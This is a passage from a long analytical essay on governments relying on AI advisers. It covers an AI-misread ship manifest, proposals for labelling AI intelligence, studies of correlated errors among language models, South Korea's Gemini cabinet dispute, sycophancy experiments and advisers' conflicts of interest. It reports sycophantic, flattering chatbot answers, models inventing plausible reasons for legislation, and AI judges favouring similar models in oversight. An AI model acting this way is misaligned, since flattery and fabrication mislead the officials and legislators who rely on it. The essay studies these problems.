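The report's format made this worse. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A well-formatted report used to be weak evidence that a trained person had spent time on its contents. An AI can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the analysis.

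An operation should not depend on the last check alone. Suppose analysts catch nine in ten mistakes before a report goes out, and officials catch nine in ten of the rest before an operation. One mistake in a hundred gets through. If analysts stop checking because they trust the chatbot, one in ten gets through, even though officials are as careful as before. It also matters whether officials check this closely before every boarding or only when somebody has a hunch.

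Human analysts also misidentify cargo, particularly equipment with both civilian and military uses, so one near miss cannot show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. But CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. They also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The office responsible for overseeing the Pentagon's use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

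The senators' letter also mentions a strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Old data misled targeters long before AI, and Directive 203 already tells analysts to consider the age of their information.

### Pfaff's proposals

Three months before CNN's story, Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University published five proposals in the CIA's journal. She argues that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider, well before they write anything down. The AI's answers sound authoritative, and an analyst under time pressure may accept them uncritically. Junior analysts may also learn less if they consult a chatbot instead of arguing with mentors.

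Her first proposal is that reports should show which parts came from AI and describe the prompts. This is easy to do and addresses the most obvious failure in the ship case. Officials who saw "a chatbot identified the cargo" at the top of the report might have checked before anyone launched an aircraft. But the label would be a weaker warning if it appeared on every report, which is likely once most analysts use AI for something. It would be more useful to label each important claim, showing whether a person has compared it with the original.

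Pfaff also wants agencies to enforce the existing requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, so that people keep doing the thinking. She proposes using several AI models together with human judgement to keep everyone from converging on the same answer. This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Her other two proposals are training in AI's weaknesses and audits that include logs, validation steps and reviews after a failure. A log would have let investigators see exactly what the analyst asked the chatbot about the manifest and what it answered, whereas no such record exists of what passed through Wei Zhongxian's hands.

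Pfaff says that AI cannot think, which many researchers would dispute, but her proposals do not depend on that claim. Even an adviser that thinks very well can misread a manifest, and its readers would still need to know where its claims came from.

### Applying the old rules to AI text

Most of Directive 203 applies to AI text unchanged, because it concerns what the reader needs to know. The rules for describing a source are harder to apply, because most of them are meant for a person or a sensor that observed something.

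| Existing requirement | How it applies to text written by AI |
|---|---|
| Cite the evidence behind each main judgement | Unchanged. The analyst has to find and read the document behind the claim |
| Separate information from judgement | Unchanged, but harder, because a chatbot may present both in the same confident tone |
| Use fixed terms for likelihood | Unchanged. The analyst still has to decide whether "likely" is justified |
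| Consider alternative explanations | Unchanged, and quicker, because an AI can list many of them |
| Report disagreements between agencies | Unchanged, but agreement means less if the agencies consulted the same model |
| Describe the source's access, motives and bias | Needs rewriting, because it assumes somebody who can say how they know |

The requirement in the first row would probably have stopped the report about the ship. An analyst who had to cite a document for the claim about nuclear components would have looked for one and found that the manifest did not support the claim. The directive may not have formally bound this analyst, because it covers the intelligence community and a military command may follow separate rules.

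The chatbot was closer to a method than a source, because it had not seen the ship and had only processed other people's information. The sources were the manifest, the intercepts and the public material, and the ordinary rules for sources apply to all of them. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe their methods. For the chatbot, that description should give the model and version, the prompt, the documents it could search and how often it gets this kind of question right.

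An interviewer can ask an informant how he knows something, whom he worked with and why he left his job. Investigators can then check his answers, as they eventually did with Curveball's employment. An analyst can also ask a chatbot how it reached a conclusion, but its explanation may not describe what produced that conclusion. As with a minister's brief, it is safer to ask for the line in the source that supports the claim and read it.

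An agency can also test a chatbot in ways that no informant would tolerate, such as giving it a thousand manifests for ships whose cargo is already known and counting its mistakes. Suppose it flags every ship that carries nuclear components, but also 5 per cent of those that do not. If one ship in a thousand carries them, the chatbot will flag that ship and about 50 others. Only about 2 per cent of its flags would then be correct, so a flag would be a good reason to read the manifest but a poor reason to send armed men aboard.

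## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

In proposing that intelligence analysts use several AI models together, Pfaff assumes that the models make different mistakes. So does a minister who asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question and feels reassured when all three agree. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption on exam questions, forecasts and rough estimates. They have found that models from rival companies are wrong together much more often than chance would explain, though how much more depends on the models and the task.

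### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's vote is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that advisers answering a yes-or-no question are each right more than half the time and make independent mistakes, so that one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the number of advisers grows.

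If three independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent. With five such advisers, the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 98.8 per cent.

Suppose the three advisers share a single judgement on 60 per cent of questions, perhaps because they learned those subjects from the same sources. On these questions the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser. On the rest, which they judge independently, it is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Over all questions it is therefore right 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 89.6, or 83.8, per cent of the time. If the advisers always share a judgement, the figure falls to 80 per cent, and consulting three is no better than consulting one.

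The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when independent advisers are each right less than half the time. If three such advisers are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. This could happen on a subject where most of what people have written is wrong.

### The effective number of advisers

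Statisticians have a formula for how much a panel is worth when its members' mistakes are related. If n advisers make errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number of advisers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always go together. The formula gives the number of independent advisers, m, whose average would be as steady as the panel's. If each adviser's error has variance v, the average of n errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of m independent errors has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten advisers with r = 0.7 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent advisers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r, which is 1.43 here.

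*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of advisers do not determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Suppose three advisers each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and any two of them share 8 of those mistakes, so the correlation is 0.25 for every pair. In one such panel, the shared mistakes all fall on the same 8 questions. The majority is wrong only on those 8, and the advisers are unanimous each time. In another, all three are wrong together on just 2 questions, and each pair shares 6 mistakes that the third adviser avoids. The majority is then wrong on 20 questions, as many as a single adviser, but one adviser dissents on 18 of them.

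The members of each panel disagree on 36 questions. A principal who follows the majority should prefer the first panel, but one who looks into every disagreement and finds the right answer should prefer the second, because it leaves only 2 mistakes undiscovered instead of 8.

### Mistakes on questions with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

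Models from the same company tended to share more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that good models may be more likely to choose those. A mistake in the answer key would also make every good model seem to fail in the same way.

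*Great Models Think Alike* reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will give the same answer to 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions, because they are usually both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count only the agreement beyond that:

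κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two advisers agree on 91 per cent of questions, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

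In one study, nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Each marker gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. The Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, but only 67 per cent from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. A minister who asks one chatbot to check another's brief may have the same problem, because the checker is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

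In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison that included three Gemini models, leading models from different companies were about as alike as models from the same company.

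Nobody has established why different models' mistakes are correlated. The companies train their models on much of the same public text and refine them with similar methods. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, a common form of reinforcement learning, by applying it to three small models. The correlation between the models' mistakes fell slightly.

### Unanimous mistakes

A principal who consults several models probably trusts their answer most when all of them agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how reliable such unanimous answers are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

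The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The models' majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the questions, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

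Some of these mistakes are presumably reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on sentences where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

A minister's questions seldom come with a list of possible answers, which may make it more likely that every model gets one wrong. Chen gave a large pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but every model was wrong on 10 of them when the options were removed. Luck explains part of the difference, since among dozens of models one will often guess correctly from a short list. AI judges also marked the written answers and might have shared a mistake. But when a program marked the answers to 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17.

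### Forecasts

Principals also ask about the future, where there is no answer to look up. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models with that correlation.

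The error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome. Two people who give a 50 per cent chance of heads before every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Averaging cannot remove that kind of error either, but the forecasters are not at fault. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of shared bias.

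Some models may have learned the outcomes during training. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence, and the correlation barely changed.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' biases had passed to people. On Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts on these questions moved towards what the models later predicted, but also towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, a model forecast 10 points above the crowd's was associated with an extra shift of only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

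That is weak evidence that people resist AI advice. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its data are consistent with a shift of up to 0.7 points. The later forecasts dated from early 2023, when probably few forecasters relied on chatbots. Metaculus users are also unusually good at forecasting, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models.

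The models may instead have learned these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be yes on the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. But this figure compares only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, so it may be a coincidence.

### Asking the same model thirty times

The easiest panel to assemble is one made of copies of the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 small open models 529 questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the mistakes had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Averaging cancelled the random differences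 between the 30 answers, but these were small compared with the error all 30 shared.

Debate made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. The copies first answered alone, then revised twice after seeing one another's answers. By the end, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the shared error was almost unchanged. A principal who reads only the conclusion of such a debate could easily mistake it for a consensus among advisers who had started with different evidence.

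Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams made up of copies of a single model. No mixture beat the most accurate single model. The models were weak, coming within a factor of about three of the right answer on at most a third of the questions, so stronger ones may behave differently.

The table lists the main measurements. Their tasks and definitions of an error differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

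| Source | Panel | Task | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one small model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Spiro | 3 models from different companies | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | Picking the better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
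| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with two prompts | Picking the better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |

### What disagreement means

Advisers will sometimes disagree even if they are independent and good at their job. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, keep Condorcet's assumptions but consider what the principal can see, which is the votes and not the right answer. They define visible dissent as a vote with at least two advisers on each side. With K advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of visible dissent is

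1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the principal sees a split on about 61 per cent of questions.

As a panel grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain. Which approaches certainty faster depends on the advisers' accuracy. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly p. The two factors are equal when p is 0.8. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel will be split more often than its majority is right. This holds for panels of 14 or more when each adviser is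 right 70 per cent of the time, and for panels of 6 or more when each is right 60 per cent.

A minister who gives up on a panel because its members keep disagreeing may therefore be rejecting good advice. A narrow majority is still less reliable than a wide one. If fourteen advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 85 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

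A principal can also use the formula to notice too much agreement. Ten independent advisers with 80 per cent accuracy should split on about 62 per cent of questions. If ten chatbots with that record split on only 20 per cent, they may be making the same mistakes. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions could also explain the low figure, so the principal would need to rule that out first. Sasahara and colleagues present theory and simulations but have not yet tested how real principals respond to a split.

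### Evidence that models differ

Some pairs of models fail on different questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models' errors over 62 tasks and finds a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Yet in Kohli's experiment, Claude and Gemini were the most similar of the 36 pairs, at 0.60. Both results can be right, because the tasks and measures differed. A government that wants independent advice on tariffs would have to test the models on questions about tariffs.

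In Chen's mathematics test, the best model solved 84 per cent of the problems, but 95 per cent were solved by at least one model. On the remaining 11 per cent, another model was right where the best model was wrong. It is difficult, however, to tell which model is right. A simple vote among three models was usually less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, a mixed panel was more accurate than repeated answers from the best model, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

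Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3 per cent. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent and the three-model panel scored 68.0. Weaker advisers may therefore be most useful on questions where the best ones are unreliable.

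The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best combinations of forecasts on questions from a Metaculus benchmark came from accurate models whose errors differed. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less like those of the other leading models. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model.

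Models could also grow further apart if each company trains its models on feedback from its own customers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid people for accurate answers.

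To see what such sorting might do, the researchers made two copies of each of three models. They trained one copy on artificial feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, and the other on artificial feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 12, 21 and 41 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. On average, the differences followed the politics of the feedback. In a smaller test with another model, the copies' answers differed on 32 per cent of questions when each copy learned only from its own audience, and on 4 per cent when both learned from the whole population.

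Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models, each of which kept learning from the users who chose it. Small initial differences between the models grew as each attracted a more partisan audience and then adapted to it. Pooling feedback across the models largely prevented this.

The 90 per cent audiences were deliberately extreme, and companies can balance the feedback they use. The experiment also concerned political opinions rather than factual mistakes. Two models that disagree about gun control may still give the same wrong figure for a hospital's costs. A minister who consulted both models would hear a wider range of views, but would hear less disagreement than before if they consulted only the one closer to their own views.

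### Correlated mistakes among human experts

Human experts also share training and sources. Tizard and Blackett separately judged Cherwell's bombing estimate to be several times too high, but they may have relied on some of the same assumptions.

Spiro cites a 2014 study for the claim that the errors of people in a crowd usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent advisers, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 5. That is still well above most of the AI panels in the table. But the human range comes from other research, which didn't use the questions that Spiro's models answered.

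Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as much as the nine models. The comparison favours people, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random from 100 annotators whose majority also defined the correct answer. The annotators were also not a panel of experts. Three economists who trained at the same university and work in the same ministry could be much more alike than these annotators were.

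*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the leading diagnoses that five AI systems and a group of doctors gave in a small set of 150 medical cases. All five systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases. In seven of those, every doctor who answered also missed it, so a second opinion from a doctor in the group would have helped in at most one. These cases may be hard, or the doctors and the systems may have learned from the same medical literature. When one AI system was wrong, another was often right. One system missed 27 diagnoses, and at least one other system was right in 19 of those cases.

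*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a hospital should find out whether its doctors and its AI fail on the same cases before it relies on one to check the other. Testing for shared mistakes is fairly easy with a panel of AI advisers. A ministry can put 500 past questions to ten models in an afternoon, record each model's errors, and count how often all ten get the same question wrong. Ten senior economists would need weeks to answer them and might refuse. The questions must be recent enough that the models did not learn the answers in training, and similar to those the minister will ask.

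The test measures only the models' own mistakes. If the evidence they all read contains a lie, another source is needed to expose it, as with Curveball.

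## South Korea, October 2026: one AI consulted by both sides

Copies of one model share the same mistakes, but they can still give different people different advice. In October 2026, South Korea's president and his opponents asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the same dispute, and each side got answers it was happy to publish.

### The dispute over the cabinet

On 2 October South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Public Prosecution Office. Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, broke with custom by attending President Lee Jae Myung's cabinet meeting on 20 October. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in the Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, notes that in the 25 years from 2000 no prosecutor-general attended a cabinet meeting and the police chief attended only three times. The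 opposition argued that an agency that might have to investigate the president should keep its distance from him. Lee also had a personal stake, because his trials on corruption charges had stopped when he took office.

On the morning of 21 October, Lee published a post on X titled "I asked Gemini". According to 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026), the post cited the constitution, which places executive power in a government headed by the president, and the Government Organization Act, which lets the president supervise the agencies. The act also provides for the heads of important agencies to attend cabinet if the prime minister designates them. The post called the case for keeping the two chiefs out "sophistry". One newspaper report, Son's *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs to Cabinet* (2026), attributed that word to Lee, while another, 이's *국정현안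 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (2026), attributed it to the chatbot.

By early afternoon, the news site Edaily was reporting that Na Kyung-won, a member of parliament for the opposition People Power Party, had also asked Gemini and received the opposite answer. According to that answer, using the president's supervisory power to justify the chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question" (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

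Her party's leaders met the next day. One of them, Kim Jae-won, took out his phone and played a three-minute recording of his conversation with Gemini, according to the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Kim also asked Gemini whether it should be president instead, and it politely declined. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, announced that Gemini had told him Lee's trials should "of course" resume.

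Lee replied that he had quoted Gemini to show that his critics were wrong about basic facts and logic, not because he needed the answer. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI".

If that is right, Gemini had almost no de facto power over the decision. Lee had been calling for these officials to attend since January, and would presumably have invited them whatever Gemini answered. He used the answer to support an existing policy, much as Britain's air minister used Cherwell's figures, though it helped him less than the figures helped the air minister. Lim (2026), in *Stop saying these things about AI*, observes that the president's method was widely mocked, and that Korea has ministries and constitutional scholars who could have interpreted the law for him.

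Lee's opponents could question the AI that advised him, for free and within hours, whereas the censors at the Ming court had no way to ask Wei Zhongxian for the best arguments against him.

### The questions each side asked

Press reports give the gist of several of the questions. The wording of Jang's comes from the Korean site iNews24.

| Who asked | Question | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Can the heads of the two agencies attend cabinet meetings? | Excluding them would deny the president's legal authority over the government |
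| *Chosun Ilbo* | Is it right to have them attend? | It is uncommon under the rules, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| Kim Jae-won | Could their attendance undermine confidence in neutral investigations? | It may be legal, but it could make investigators look less independent |
| Jang Dong-hyeok | What should happen with Lee's trials? | They should of course resume |

Lee asked whether something was allowed, the newspaper asked whether it was right, Kim asked about one possible drawback, and Jang asked about a different subject. Most of the answers they received can be true together. The law may let the prime minister designate an agency head who would not normally attend, and the visit may still damage public trust. The answer Kim played to his colleagues included both points. Na's complaint about biased questions was fair, but it applied to Kim's question as well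 as Lee's.

The wording of the question is only one possible reason for the different answers. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites researchers who note that a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A chatbot may also adapt to what it has stored about a user. Politicians also choose what to publish, and an opposition politician whose answer favoured Lee had no reason to read it out. If Gemini supports a position only 30 per cent of the time, someone who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one supportive answer.

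The case is still some evidence against the common fear that a country whose politicians all consult the same AI system will hear only one opinion, because both sides got arguments from Gemini.

### What flattering advice does to decisions

The word "sophistry" may be a sign of sycophancy, because explaining who may attend a cabinet meeting doesn't require calling the other side dishonest. But if Lee's full prompt asked for a rebuttal, Gemini was only following instructions.

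Lim writes that developers tune chatbots to satisfy the user, so the chatbots tend to agree unless the user pushes them to object. This seems to imply that they make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* on about 1,500 American adults with 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

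Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They read about a decision and reported which way they were leaning. The researchers then assigned them at random to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes first, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

The ordinary chatbot's advice was clearly slanted towards the user. 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 kinds of decision. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found a similar level of sycophancy on average.

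The participants' decisions moved the other way. Among people who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

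A likely reason is that people have already thought of the arguments on their own side. Suppose a minister who favours a bill knows four reasons for it and one against. A chatbot lists five reasons for it and three against, including all those the minister knew. Although 62.5 per cent of the listed reasons favour the bill, the minister has learned one new reason for it and two against.

Sycophancy still did harm. When the AI was instructed to encourage the user, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77 per cent, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. People who used this version were no more extreme than people who had decided alone, but they lost most of the moderating effect of ordinary advice. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests the market may not reward sycophancy.

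These results apply best to someone who has not yet decided. Lee had already taken a public position, and politicians in that situation want arguments they can use. A three-minute conversation about a few dollars is also very different from a minister's use of a chatbot for an hour or two a day. The moderating effect did not fade over the ten decisions and was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, but neither finding rules out the slow growth of reliance that Oberman's model describes.

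The gap may have narrowed because people who started far apart moved towards the truth or, less comfortably, towards the opinion of the system they all consulted. The gain in accuracy suggests they moved towards the truth on questions that have a right answer, but most political questions have no right answer that a researcher can check.

### One slant and 300 legislators

South Korea's National Assembly has 300 members. Suppose they all take advice before a vote, and the advice changes each member's chance of voting yes by about 3 percentage points. If the members use different advisers with independent biases, the biases towards yes and towards no mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their combined effect is √300 × 0.03, or about half a vote. If every member uses the same adviser, and it leans 3 points towards yes, the expected number of yes votes rises by 300 × 0.03, or 9.

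If a bill needs 151 votes and each member would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, the nine extra votes from the shared bias would raise the bill's chance of passing from 48 per cent to 84 per cent.

The example exaggerates the danger in a normal parliament, where most members vote with their party whatever anyone advises. If only 40 of the 300 are open to persuasion, the same bias moves 1.2 votes. The bias might have more effect earlier, when members and their staff decide which bills to write and which amendments to propose.

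Opposing answers like those Gemini gave in October could still share a bias. If each answer were scored from 0 to 100 for how strongly it supports the president, a fair system might average 70 for his allies and 30 for his opponents, because it adapts to each. A system slanted in his favour might average 75 and 35. The gap is 40 points in both cases, so two politicians comparing their answers would find the same amount of disagreement whether or not the system was biased.

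### Who would notice

The legislators would have trouble seeing the bias in the results. In the evenly divided assembly above, chance typically moves the total by about 9 votes, so they couldn't detect the bias from a single result. A 9-vote shift repeated over a hundred roll calls would stand out, but only to somebody who knew how the assembly would have voted without the AI.

A party that suffers from a slant in an AI's answers at least has a reason to look for it. Na's party, as the opposition, clearly has that reason. For little money, it could put matching questions for and against the president to Gemini a few hundred times and check whether the answers for one side were consistently stronger.

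Nobody in parliament has that motive when a slant helps or harms both sides equally. If Gemini advised every party on a bill to regulate Google's app store and understated the case for it each time, whether deliberately or not, government and opposition might readily agree on a weak bill. App developers would be the most likely to object, but they would not have been part of the conversation.

Politicians can find out whom a human adviser used to work for, but they cannot inspect a model's training data in the same way, as Lucau and Voicu (2026) point out in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* Lucau and Voicu asked six models for the reasons behind each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals, then compared the answers with the official memoranda. The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, but invented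 plausible reasons for politically unusual ones.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of local politics is a bigger risk for legislators than a stable ideological slant. That is plausible, although their test measured how closely a model reproduced the official case for a law, and another AI did much of the marking. Ignorance can also bias many legislators in the same way. If 300 members ask about the same obscure bill and most receive the same invented reason for it, they may end up debating a purpose the bill never had.

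Many parliaments already have a research service that briefs members of every party, and a slant in its reports could spread in the same way. But a published report gives every reader the same text, so a critic needs only one copy to expose the slant. With a chatbot, the critic has to collect many private answers, or regularly ask it a fixed set of questions and publish the results. A parliament could have its research service run those questions, preferably written by people from all parties and by outsiders whom the parties tend to forget.

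### Lawyers, consultants and providers

A human adviser who had helped both Lee and Na with their arguments would have been expected to explain why. Lawyers have the strictest rules. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to represent two clients whose interests directly conflict unless both give informed consent in writing. If one client is suing the other in the same case, the rules forbid it even with consent. The restriction usually extends to every lawyer in the firm, and the duty to keep a client's secrets continues after the work ends.

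English courts have applied a similar duty to accountants. In the late 1990s KPMG helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a private lawsuit and learned a good deal about his finances. Brunei's investment agency, which he had chaired, then hired KPMG to investigate what had happened to its money. KPMG used different staff and set up barriers to keep information from passing between the two teams. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped KPMG from doing the work, because the firm could not show that there was no real risk of the prince's secrets reaching the second team.

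Management consultants have no equivalent licensing body and rely more on contracts and their own policies to manage conflicts of interest. In 2022 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked both for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and for makers of opioid painkillers. McKinsey denied there was a conflict of interest.

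These rules protect a client's secrets and the adviser's loyalty. Loyalty may be less of a problem with an AI. A lawyer who represents both sides might go easy on one to please the other, but a copy of Gemini helping Na normally doesn't know what another copy told Lee. The copies are a little like English barristers who share offices, or chambers, and regularly appear against each other in court. The courts accept this because the barristers are self-employed and keep their papers apart. But copies of Gemini may all make the same mistakes, which barristers in the same chambers do not.

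Secrets are a greater concern, because the provider may hold both sides' questions even if no copy of the model sees both, and questions can reveal plans. Someone who asks which of five grounds for impeachment is weakest reveals that an impeachment motion with five grounds is under discussion. Suppose a ministry asks a chatbot how to open negotiations for a building that it would buy for up to £50 million, and the owner asks the same chatbot how to sell it for at least £35 million. Anyone who could read both conversations would know that a deal was possible and roughly what each side would accept. An employee could sell that information, or the provider could skew the chatbot's advice to push the price towards £50 million. There is no evidence that Google did anything like this with the Korean conversations.

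One reasonable objection to treating a chatbot like a law firm is that search engines have taken questions from both sides of disputes for decades, and nobody expects them to follow lawyers' rules. But people type much more into a chatbot. Someone who asks it to improve a draft speech gives it the speech, while a search for an article of the Government Organization Act reveals an interest in the law.

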